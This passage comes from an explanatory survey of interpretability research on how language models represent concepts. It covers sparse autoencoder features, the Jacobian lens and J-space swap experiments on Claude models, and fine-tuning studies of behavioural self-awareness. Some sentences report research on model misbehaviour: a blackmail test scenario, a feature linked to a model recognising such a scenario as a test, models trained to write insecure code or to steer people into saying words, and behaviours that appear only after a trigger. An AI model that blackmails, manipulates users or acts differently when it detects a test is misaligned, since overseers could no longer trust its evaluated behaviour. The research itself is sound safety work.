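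That gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the rewriting removed the words that the token-level features responded to. On the original passages, one of the token-level autoencoders had the best overall detection rate for the five kinds of reasoning tested. But the result shows that a feature can appear to detect backtracking in natural text while depending on words that usually accompany it. An abstraction test has to separate things that usually occur together, as Freiesleben's blue basketballs and orange pumpkins would.

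### Changing script, wording and language

Serbian offers an unusually clean way to change surface form because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing a word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this to separate the effects of script, wording, language and meaning. The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each sentence had a paraphrase and was matched with a sentence of similar length on an unrelated subject. Native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases.

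Karne ran each sentence through Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, and recorded which autoencoder features were active at the last token. If *A* and *B* are the sets of active features for two sentences, their overlap is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of features they share divided by the number active for at least one of them. At one middle layer, a sentence activated about 22 features on average. The last column below gives the number that two such sets would share at each level of overlap.

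| What changes | Comparison | Mean overlap over all layers | Shared, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

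Changing the script probably matters least because it keeps every word and the grammar. The model does receive different tokens, with Cyrillic sentences averaging 45 and Latin ones about 40, but differences in token count explained only about 3 percent of the variation in overlap. A paraphrase changes some words, though the instructions for writing paraphrases required names, numbers and technical terms to stay the same. A translation changes nearly all the words and some of the grammar. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so a more distant pair of languages might share fewer features.

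The comparison between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase is the most informative, because the two have little in common except their meaning. Their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences, which is good evidence that some features respond to meaning even when the form changes completely. Karne found the same general pattern in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama-3.1-8B, although the overlaps in Llama were lower.

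The test measures how abstract a whole set of features is, but not how general the features are. A feature for one skier and a feature for sport in general could both stay active when a sentence is translated, and both would raise the overlap equally. Very general features might be active for almost any sentence, but the comparison with unrelated sentences accounts for those.

### Feature splitting and absorption

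One feature is more general than another if it responds to everything that activates the other and to other things as well. How often a feature is active is a poor measure of generality, since a feature for the word "the" would be active constantly but respond to a very narrow class of inputs. It is better to check whether one feature's class includes the other's, but two side effects of training sparse autoencoders interfere with this comparison.

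In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attribute this to the pressure for accurate reconstruction, which favours specialised features. Suppose a model represents each of ten dog breeds as the sum of two vectors. One, *d*, has length 1 and is common to all dogs. The other has length ½ and is specific to the breed. All these vectors are at right angles to one another.

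If the dictionary has room for only one dog feature, the best choice is close to *d*, which responds to every breed and leaves a squared error of about 0.2 per dog. With room for ten features, the autoencoder can store the complete vector for each breed and rebuild every dog exactly. With room for eleven, it could store *d* and the ten breed-specific parts separately. But a penalty on total strength would still favour the ten complete breeds, just as it favoured a single "red circle" feature, because each dog would need a strength of about 1.12 instead of 1.5. The larger dictionary therefore has no general dog feature, even though every dog's activations contain *d*.

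In absorption, the wide feature remains but has exceptions. For example, the "s" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied misses "short". Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of a direction for starting with "s" and a direction for that particular word. An autoencoder could use one feature for each direction, or it could build the "s" direction into its feature for "short" and leave the "s" feature off for that word. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second has one active feature instead of two.

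A researcher who saw the "s" feature respond to "snake", "sister" and thousands of other words would reasonably describe it as detecting an initial "s", and would discover the exception only by testing "short". A feature for deception could similarly miss one common kind of lie. Absorption also makes the comparison of classes unreliable. The "s" feature no longer responds to everything that activates the "short" feature, so by the inclusion test it isn't more general, even though words beginning with "s" include "short".

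In such a case, the language model's activations for "short" still contain the "s" direction, and a probe could find it there. The gap is in the autoencoder's summary of those activations, so the language model hasn't made a mistake. Anyone who applies the error criterion to a model needs to distinguish the model's mistakes from gaps in the autoencoder's summary, because a feature that fails to respond may only show how the autoencoder divided up the activations.

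### Building levels into the dictionary

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to reduce splitting. In training, a small first group of features must rebuild the activations on its own, then a larger group that contains the first must do the same, and so on up to the whole dictionary. If the first group has room for only one dog feature, a corgi feature would rebuild the other nine breeds poorly, so training favours something close to *d*. Later features can add what is specific to each breed. The drawback is that representing a dog now takes two active features.

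Muchane and colleagues note that a Matryoshka dictionary is still a flat list, in which nothing records that "corgi" belongs under "dog". Their hierarchical autoencoder attaches a small second autoencoder to each top-level feature. The design follows earlier research on language models, which found that they represent a narrow class as the sum of a wide one and a difference within it:

corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

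For activations *x*, the rebuilt version is

*x̂* = Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *U*ⱼ*s*ⱼ)

The sum covers only the active top-level features. For each one, *d*ⱼ is its direction, *z*ⱼ is its strength, and *s*ⱼ is the output of its attached autoencoder, which selects one of 16 or 64 sub-features. *U*ⱼ converts that output back into the model's activation space. A sub-feature can contribute only when its top-level feature is active, so the corgi sub-feature cannot replace "dog", although another top-level feature still could.

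Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in several languages. They report that it rebuilt the activations more accurately than a standard autoencoder and that its features were at least as easy to interpret. One top-level feature responds to "nuptials", "betrothed", and the Serbian and Hindi words for a wedding or marriage in the titles of a television show and a film. It has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage.

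In this case, the sub-features are related to the top-level feature by subject, since a divorce isn't a kind of marriage in the way that a corgi is a kind of dog. The hierarchy reflects which activations can be reconstructed together, and this may or may not match which classes include others. Finding out whether a model has a wider class still requires testing what the feature responds to.

### Do the levels belong to the model?

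In the ten-breed example, the model's activations are the same whichever dictionary researchers train on them. Whether "dog" appears as a feature depends on the dictionary's size and on how training penalises active features. So if a large dictionary lacks a wide feature, that is poor evidence that the model lacks the wide class.

Researchers can also look for the class without an autoencoder. They could train a decoder to tell corgis from Siamese cats, then test it on greyhounds and Persian cats. Success would suggest the model represents something common to dogs, because neither test breed was in the training examples. This is cross-condition generalisation again, but here it measures generality because the held-back conditions are other members of the class rather than other surface forms of the same thing. In the example, the decoder would succeed because every dog's activations contain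 *d*, provided cats also share a vector of their own.

The vector *d* would then be a property of the model, but the number of levels is harder to attribute to the model. The hierarchical autoencoder always returns two levels because its designers built in two, and a dictionary of fixed size can divide classes only a limited number of times. In the census, the share of semantic features doubled when the researchers changed how the autoencoder processed the text.

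Comparisons seem to depend less on the tool than counts do. Karne repeated the test of overlaps with dictionaries of about 262,000 features instead of 16,000. All the overlaps fell, but their order and the way they varied between layers hardly changed. Boggust and colleagues also found a trend towards longer expressions in later layers with both dictionary sizes they used for Gemma-2-2B. A comparative claim, such as that a model's features survive a change of script better than a change of language, is therefore safer than a 
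count, such as that 17 percent of its features are semantic.

### Does depth track abstraction?

Neural networks are often thought to handle surface details in early layers and increasingly abstract features in later ones, and some evidence supports this. Features for single words in GPT-2 Small are concentrated in the first layer, and units in the scene network matched more kinds of object in layers closer to its last convolutional layer. Boggust and colleagues needed longer expressions for later layers of language models, which is also consistent with this view.

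Karne's results suggest a different pattern for language models. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines, possibly because the final layers prepare the next token, which belongs to a particular language and script. The overlap between the two Serbian scripts also falls sharply near the output, which is consistent with this explanation, though Karne regards the evidence as only suggestive.

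Karne also followed individual features. The selected features were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and their automated descriptions referred to content and not to form. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
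|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In deeper layers, the features responded more reliably to English paraphrases and less reliably to Serbian. They became more abstract with respect to wording but less so with respect to language and script. The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how Karne chose the features, which had to respond to English and Russian. But that choice did not favour either the Latin or the Cyrillic form of Serbian, and the features' responses to those two forms also became less alike. Karne suggests that deeper features may respond most reliably to the forms that were most common in training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3 percent of web pages in a large public collection, and most Serbian text online is probably in Latin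 letters.

Some of these failures may come more from the descriptions than from the features. Karne checked 60 of them by hand and found that the described content was at least partly present in only 58 percent of the sentences. One feature described as "emergency preparedness" responded to the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not to the Cyrillic Serbian version. The feature evidently responds to something broader than its description, or to something else entirely.

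The two patterns are compatible. Boggust and colleagues used mostly English text, so their expressions could show that later features have more complicated conditions, but not whether those features depend on English. A late feature might respond only to a certain kind of political argument, however someone words it in English, and still not respond to the same argument in Serbian. The lower-middle layers look like a better place than the last ones to search for classes that a model represents similarly across languages.

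## What happens inside a language model when it uses a class without naming it?

A model that continues a Spanish passage in Spanish has sorted the passage by language, even if the word "Spanish" appears in neither the passage nor the continuation. The word might still play a part inside the model as an unspoken step, or the model might manage without it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell which. The Anthropic researchers looked for internal directions that dispose a model to say particular words, then tested which tasks depend on those directions. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's commercial models, with some tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

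### The Jacobian lens

In a transformer, each token has a list of activations that every layer adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a matrix, *W*ᵤ, to get a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An older method, the logit lens, applies *W*ᵤ to the activations at earlier layers to see which tokens they favour. It works well in late layers but often returns meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because they arrange the same information differently.

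The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change in an earlier layer would affect the last one. For each layer *l*, it uses the matrix

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*ₗ(*t*)]

Here *h*ₗ(*t*) is the list of activations at layer *l* for the token at position *t*, and the top of the fraction is the list after the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction is a table of rates, called a Jacobian, which records how much each number at the end changes when each number at layer *l* changes slightly. E stands for the average over positions in 1,000 samples of text, each 128 tokens long. To read a set of activations *h*, one calculates

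lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

The function norm is the model's usual rescaling before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words.

Averaging over texts separates what a direction represents from how the model uses it in one text. Suppose a push along some direction always raises the logit of "ant" by 1. It also raises "six" by 2 in a text about legs, "small" by 2 in a text about size, and a different word by 2 in each of two other texts. Someone who saw only the first text would label the direction "six". Averaged over all four texts, "ant" rises by 1 and each of the other words by ½, so the label is "ant".

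Each row of *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ is a direction for one vocabulary token, so each direction is already labeled with a word, whereas someone has to describe a sparse autoencoder's features after training. The label means only that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say that word now or later. It is not a report by the model, which may never say the word.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the readouts are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the layers and give the next token in the last few. In between, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are often words for things that are in neither the input nor the output. For instance, when the model was given a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, before the answer "8".

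### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so sums of the tokens' directions could produce any activation. To pick out the part of an activation that a few words can account for, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of at most *k* of these directions, each with a strength of zero or more. They usually set *k* no higher than 25.

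With the three arrows 120 degrees apart on a flat sheet, every point is a sum of scaled copies of two arrows, but if *k* is 1, only the points along a single arrow are in the J-space. A point at distance 1 from the centre, midway between two arrows, is 60 degrees from each. The nearest points in the J-space are on those two arrows, at distance 1/2 from the centre. Either one accounts for a quarter of the original point's squared length, and the other three quarters lies outside the J-space.

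In the layers measured, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain, so most of what the model represents is outside the J-space.

### Spanish passages and line breaks

A word in the readout may have no effect on the output, just as a probe can find information that a network doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues tested for effects by swapping two words. If the activations contain an amount *a* of the direction *v*₁ for "Spanish" and *b* of the direction *v*₂ for "French", the swap changes them to

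*h* + (*b* − *a*)*v*₁ + (*a* − *b*)*v*₂

which exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone. They ran one set of tests on eight passages in various languages, none of which named its language, and another on eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. The results depended on what the model had to do:

| Task | Is the name in the readout? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
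| Continue the passage in its language | yes | no |
| Say whether the passage switches language | yes | no |
| Name the language | yes | yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | yes | yes |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right width | no | no |
| Say how many characters a line has | yes | yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | yes | yes |

After the swap from Spanish to French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence the researchers inserted, although the swap should have made the surrounding text count as French too.

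"Spanish" was in the readout about equally often in all four language tasks, so its presence alone doesn't show what the model uses it for. The researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, so the model could still draw on the passage's Spanish words when continuing the text. The result shows that continuing in Spanish doesn't depend on the name at the question's tokens, while naming the language does. It is weaker evidence that the name plays no part anywhere in the continuation.

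In the line-breaking test, the model continued each text and started new lines near the right column, but no number ranked among the top three words of the readout at any point. When the researchers asked how long a line was in one of these passages, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions and the model answered 46. They then swapped each number in the forties for its counterpart in the sixties, and the answer changed to 65, where an exact exchange would have given 66. The error may come from neighbouring numbers, since in a similar task the readout for a line of 40 characters also contained 39, 41 and 43. The model answered "F" when asked for the first letter of the number, and the swap changed this answer to "S".

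The same swap did not move the line breaks. This adds little evidence, because if *a* and *b* are both close to zero, swapping them changes almost nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly when the readout had no numbers in it.

The model must have got the line's length from something else. In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the earlier finding behind this test. Language models track how many characters each word has and how many are on the line so far, because this helps them predict where a line will end. Gurnee and colleagues didn't alter that count directly, so their claim that the model uses the same information in all three tasks rests partly on the earlier work.

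### Using a property without its name

A test involving grammar gave a similar result without any swap. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout as it read the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, the model answered correctly, and words related to "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage. The passage was identical both times, so the change in the readout came from the question.

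They found the same pattern with past tense, British spelling, formality, tone, and singular or plural. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour" whether or not a word for the dialect was in the readout. In each case, the model acted on a class whose name was absent or nearly absent from the part of its activity that the lens can read.

These tests do not show whether the class is somewhere else in the activations. To look for it, the researchers built probes for programming language, tense, part of speech and capital letters, and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. They then compared the effects of real examples with those of instructions to imagine something. Real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, though the word "past" stayed far down the readout. When the researchers told the model to imagine that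 some JavaScript code was Python, "Python" rose in the readout, but the probe for Python code hardly moved.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can represent a class separately from its name. But it doesn't show that the model uses the representations these probes detect, because the researchers did not intervene on them.

### A small part with a large effect

The experiments so far compare tasks, but Gurnee and colleagues also split the representation of a single concept into two parts and compared their effects. They recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The J-space part was the sum of 16 lens directions that best matched the result, and the other part was the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance.

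To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They tried to replace the model's choice with another item by changing the activations at every token, and made every change the same size. Swapping the lens directions themselves put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials. Swapping the J-space part of the concept did so in 59 percent, and swapping the other part did so in 5 percent. This last effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original level, so the other part seems to have worked by changing the J-space in later layers.

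The method selects lens directions for their effect on words, so it is not surprising that they control what the model reports. It is more surprising that the other 93 percent or so of the representation has almost no effect of its own.

The method does not guarantee that unspoken reasoning steps will use the same directions, but in the prompt about webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the new answer in 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" swap took effect about 17 percent earlier than a swap of "8". This suggests that the "spider" direction does not already contain some of the answer, because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

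The researchers then built probes for these unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each probe into the same two parts, the J-space part and the rest. In 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61 percent of the time, although that part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer 28 percent of the time, but only 6 percent of the time when the J-space activity was kept at its original level. A wordless representation can therefore affect reasoning, but in these prompts it did so mostly through directions linked to words.

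### One representation, many uses

If the model has one representation of France that many processes can use, replacing it should change the answers to different questions consistently. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of France with that of China, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and twelve swaps for each question. At ordinary strength, 76 of the 192 swaps made the new answer the model's first choice, and 101 did at double strength.

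Within these totals, results varied widely by category. At ordinary strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries, none of 48 for number words, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined. Swaps worked better when the original word was already strongly present in the J-space, and number words had the weakest presence.

The failure with number words may mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them in a form that the directions for number words don't match. Another experiment suggests that the explanation depends on where a number comes from. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the readout. Replacing 42 with 63 changed the answer to 70, which is 63 + 7, and replacing 21 with 63 changed it to 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the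 first addition apparently took place outside the J-space.

The model's weights also suggest that information in the J-space is unusually easy for other processes to use. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, but it did not boost the output directions of single neurons in this way. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, specialise in passing on J-space contents. When the researchers disabled the top 1 percent of these heads, the share of trials in which the model could report a concept injected into its activations fell from 54 percent to 9 percent. The most likely next token in ordinary text changed at only 5 percent of positions.

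### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next tested how much the model could do with most of its J-space activity removed. At every token, in a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They did this on fourteen tasks and compared the results with those of the intact Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

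| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none | multiple-choice questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Fell well below intact Haiku 4.5 | decoding a cipher; completing analogies; summarising; trivia; reasoning with an unspoken step; translating; writing sonnets |
| Depended on the format | school mathematics problems, which suffered less when the model wrote out its steps |

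Several of the tasks the model could still do after the removal involve sorting. To pick the odd one out, the model has to group the other items together, and it did this about as well as before. But its performance on reasoning with an unspoken step fell almost to zero with the heaviest removal. The researchers removed only ten directions at a time, so some verbal content probably remained, and the tasks the model could still do may not be entirely independent of the J-space.

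Gurnee and colleagues call the surviving tasks "automatic" and suggest defining a task as automatic for a language model if the model doesn't need the J-space to do it. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition. The researchers accept that they can't yet predict which tasks need the J-space. For example, trivia and multiple-choice questions both depend on remembered facts, but the model got worse only at trivia.

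A class's name can also have different effects at different depths. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France without naming it. After researchers removed the "France" direction from the earlier part of the middle layers, the model could still name the country. But when they asked for a country the sentence was not about, the model wrongly gave the implied country about five times as often as before, across 63 such examples. The model apparently uses the name in these earlier layers to avoid an answer, and only in later layers to give one.

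### Not named now, or not nameable?

A class can go unnamed in several ways. While the model continues a Spanish passage, "Spanish" is in the J-space but not in the output. During line breaking, the number is not in the J-space, but a question brings it there. A third possibility is a class that the model could not name in response to any question. The tests on passages provide no evidence about this last case, because the researchers had to choose a word before they could look for it.

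A word's absence from the lens's output is also poor evidence that the model cannot name the class. The lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, and many words consist of several tokens. When an unspoken step was "photosynthesis", the lens showed at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for about 12,700 common words by having Claude write passages that lead up to each word, averaging the activations just before it, and adjusting the result to separate that word from the others. These directions recovered unspoken steps about equally well whether the word had one token or four, while the original lens did much worse on longer words. However, the new directions sometimes indicated the answer too early, without the intermediate step.

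A class may also appear in the readout through its members. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". After eight animals, it consisted mostly of animal words, including some that the model had not yet reached in the list. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the category through the words that belong to it. A researcher who looked only for the word "animal" could have missed the category.

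Most features found by sparse autoencoders have no close match among the lens directions. At most about 15 percent of one dictionary's features matched a few words strongly without simply driving the next token. The others include features for the variable in a loop that counts down and for the first digit of a page range in a citation. People can describe each in a phrase, and perhaps the model can too. The lens shows only that neither corresponds to one or a few tokens.

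For features that do match a word, the lens can correct a researcher's description. One feature responded most strongly to technical passages, including ones on neutron capture and the expansion of the universe, which suggests a label such as "scientific writing". Its lens readout was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages apparently included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. The same feature was active in an artificial scenario that researchers use to test whether a model will blackmail someone. When they suppressed the feature, the model's output described the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 trials, down from 28.

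Even a correct list of words doesn't show how they fit together. If a readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show which is a property of which. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether these are noise or classes that lack a one-token name. It is also uncertain whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read them.

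### Comparison with the brain, and outside checks

Gurnee and colleagues designed their tests around global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly independently, and a shared workspace of limited capacity that makes selected information available to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, think the J-space serves many of the same functions. The model can report the J-space's contents, use them in many tasks and do without them in routine ones.

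They also point out several differences. In their theory, the brain's workspace relies on dedicated neurons with long connections and on signals that loop back, while the J-space shares its units with everything else, and information passes through the layers in only one direction for each token. The J-space's capacity also looked too large at first, because about 25 lens directions are typically active at once and people can hold only three or four items in working memory. The gap was smaller in later tests with lists of unrelated words, where only about six of the words stayed in the J-space across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

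Dehaene and Naccache asked whether information enters the J-space all at once, as the theory says it does in the brain. In response to such questions, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model blends of two country names instead of a single name. Activations in the early layers followed the proportions of the blend. From around the start of the middle layers, they settled near one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. So the model eventually sorts even an ambiguous input into one class.

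A second proposal is to test whether the J-space helps connect words across a delay. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with a varying number of unrelated words between them. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results suggest that removing J-space activity impairs prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words are adjacent. If this holds up, it would fit the idea that a class's name matters more when the model has to carry information forward than when it responds to its immediate input.

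These comments are not a fully independent check, because the two neuroscientists discussed the work with one of its lead researchers while it was still changing. Gurnee and colleagues also work for the company that makes the models they studied, and outsiders cannot inspect those models' internal activity. The main experiments used small sets of prompts that the team wrote or chose.

Outsiders can test the method on other models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the release of the code and an online demonstration that uses models with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs"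 and "claws" followed in layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

This confirms on one prompt that the lens can find an unspoken step in a model Anthropic did not make. A readout cannot confirm that the model uses the step, but Gurnee and colleagues cite some earlier evidence that models use such steps. Li and others found unspoken steps with the logit lens and changed the answer by altering them. The contrast between naming a class and merely acting on it needs a more demanding test, in which someone repeats the swaps on open models with their own passages.

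### Is the count in line breaking a concept?

The count that guides line breaks appears to meet the sorting criterion. It groups places in a text by how far along the line they are, regardless of the words, and the model acts on it by starting a new line. The breaks alone do not show which class this is, because "about 46 characters long" and "nearly full" can lead to the same break.

The count also meets the weaker error criterion. The text has a definite line width, so a break ten characters too early would be wrong whether or not the model noticed. To meet the stronger form, the model would have to detect a misplaced break, which these experiments did not test. The missing number does not affect the language criterion, which requires the thinker to use a language but not to have a word for each class.

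Combination and inference are harder to judge. While the model is breaking lines, the count's only known effect is on the line break. When someone asks for the first letter of the number, the model combines the count with spelling to reach "F", so it draws at least one conclusion from the count.

But the number that appears in the J-space may be a second representation, which the model builds from the first only when a question requires it. Then the count used for line breaks would supply information to a concept without being one. If the two are the same representation in different forms, the model can combine the count with other things even though line breaking never requires it. Quilty-Dunn's argument would then apply, since a thinker can have a concept it is not in a position to use. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that brings information into the J-space, so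 their experiments are compatible with both possibilities.

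## Can models name the classes they act on when asked?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could say how long a line was as soon as someone asked, but the text was in the prompt. Naming a class is harder when a model has learned it from training examples that never name it and aren't in the prompt.

### Naming what the training data left out

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes early experiments of this kind. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Each example gave the distance or direction between a known city and an unnamed one, which had a label such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed city, and no example revealed its identity. When the researchers later asked for its name, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. They also gave an average probability of 57 percent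 to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Other models learned from pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and could then write out the rule (divide by three and round down). These tasks gave each hidden rule or city a made-up name that the model could attach what it learned to. In a harder version, the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. The models identified the two functions more often than chance, but still did poorly.

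GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. The fine-tuned models therefore probably formed the relevant information during training, rather than recalling their training examples and working out the answer when asked.

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues extended this approach to a model's own behaviour in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50 percent chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. When they asked a model to describe how it tends to choose between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking", although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Other models learned to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game of getting someone to say a target word without the model using that word.

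Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments on open models. They left the original weights *W* alone and trained a small addition to them, called an adapter. In its smallest form, the adapted layer computes

*h* = *Wx* + α(*Ax*)*B*

Here *x* is the layer's input and α is a fixed scale. *A* is a single row of weights, so *Ax* is one number, and *B* is a single direction. Whatever the input, the adapter can only add more or less of that direction. Bozoukov and colleagues also tried a fixed vector, added to the activations in the same amount every time. They fitted it only to make the trained responses more likely. The table shows how often the models' answers showed awareness of the trained behaviour:

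| Trained behaviour | Large adapter in all layers | Smallest adapter in one layer | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The fixed vector suggests how a model can name a class that is never named in its fine-tuning examples. A direction that makes the model choose gambles may already be connected with words for risk, because the model was trained on so much text about risk. Fine-tuning would then strengthen a representation already connected with those words, which the model could use to name the class. If so, these experiments show that a model can name a familiar class it has newly learned to act on, but not that it can name an unfamiliar one.

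Some of the questions also make naming easy. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" supplies both answers, so the model only has to choose. Asking for a dictionary definition of the word it steers someone into saying is a stricter test, and such questions may partly explain the lower scores for Make Me Say.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes this ability as unreliable in models that have not been trained to report their behaviour, and proposes adapters that provide such training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites evidence that the ability weakens when a model shows the behaviour only after a particular trigger.

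### Choosing the right description but missing the name

People sometimes know what an object is for but cannot think of its name. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) looked for a similar pattern in three small open models. Each model had to name 200 objects from descriptions that left out the name. In a separate test, the model received the name and had to choose the right description from four. One wrong description was of a closely related object, and the other two were of objects from different fields.

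| Result | Qwen2-0.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the object | 30 | 148 | 138 |
| Missed the name, chose the right description | 65 | 33 | 39 |
| Failed both tests | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| Unclear | 78 | 14 | 17 |

Choosing the right description shows that a model can get from the name to the description, but not that the description alone leads it to represent the object, so Cárdenas Piepereit also examined the activations. The study compared the model's state just before the name was due with its state after reading the name, and tested the right name against ten others of similar familiarity and length. A score of 1 means that the right name was always the closest match, and guessing would average 0.27. The best layers scored between 0.73 and 0.91, so the description produced a state related to the name.

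It is less clear that this state helps produce the name. Copying the activations for a whole description into a prompt with no description made the name much more likely, but this is almost the same as supplying the description. Copying only the activations at the last word before the name had almost no effect halfway through the models. The effect grew in later layers, where it was larger than the effect from a closely related object's description. Another method, in which the model describes an activation in words, stayed near chance.

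The study then checked whether the state is still present when the model cannot name the object. If it is, a description of the object and a paraphrase of that description should produce similar activations. This tests whether the state abstracts away from wording. Phi-3-mini's matching score was 0.87 for unnamed objects and 0.83 for comparable named ones. SmolLM2's was 0.78 for unnamed objects and 0.93 for named ones.

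The Phi-3-mini result suggests that a model can represent an object consistently even when it fails to name the object. The difference in SmolLM2 is in the opposite direction, but its plausible range includes zero, and part of it was already present in the individual word representations before the model processed the sentences. Qwen2 provided only 15 pairs of objects, too few for a conclusion.

*Before the Word* is a single-author preprint on small models. AI agents wrote the descriptions and ran the experiments, and the author added most of the robustness checks after an internal review of the first draft. The mixed result is a reason not to assume that a model lacks a concept whenever it fails to name it, but it is little evidence about large models.

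### Correct definitions, failed applications

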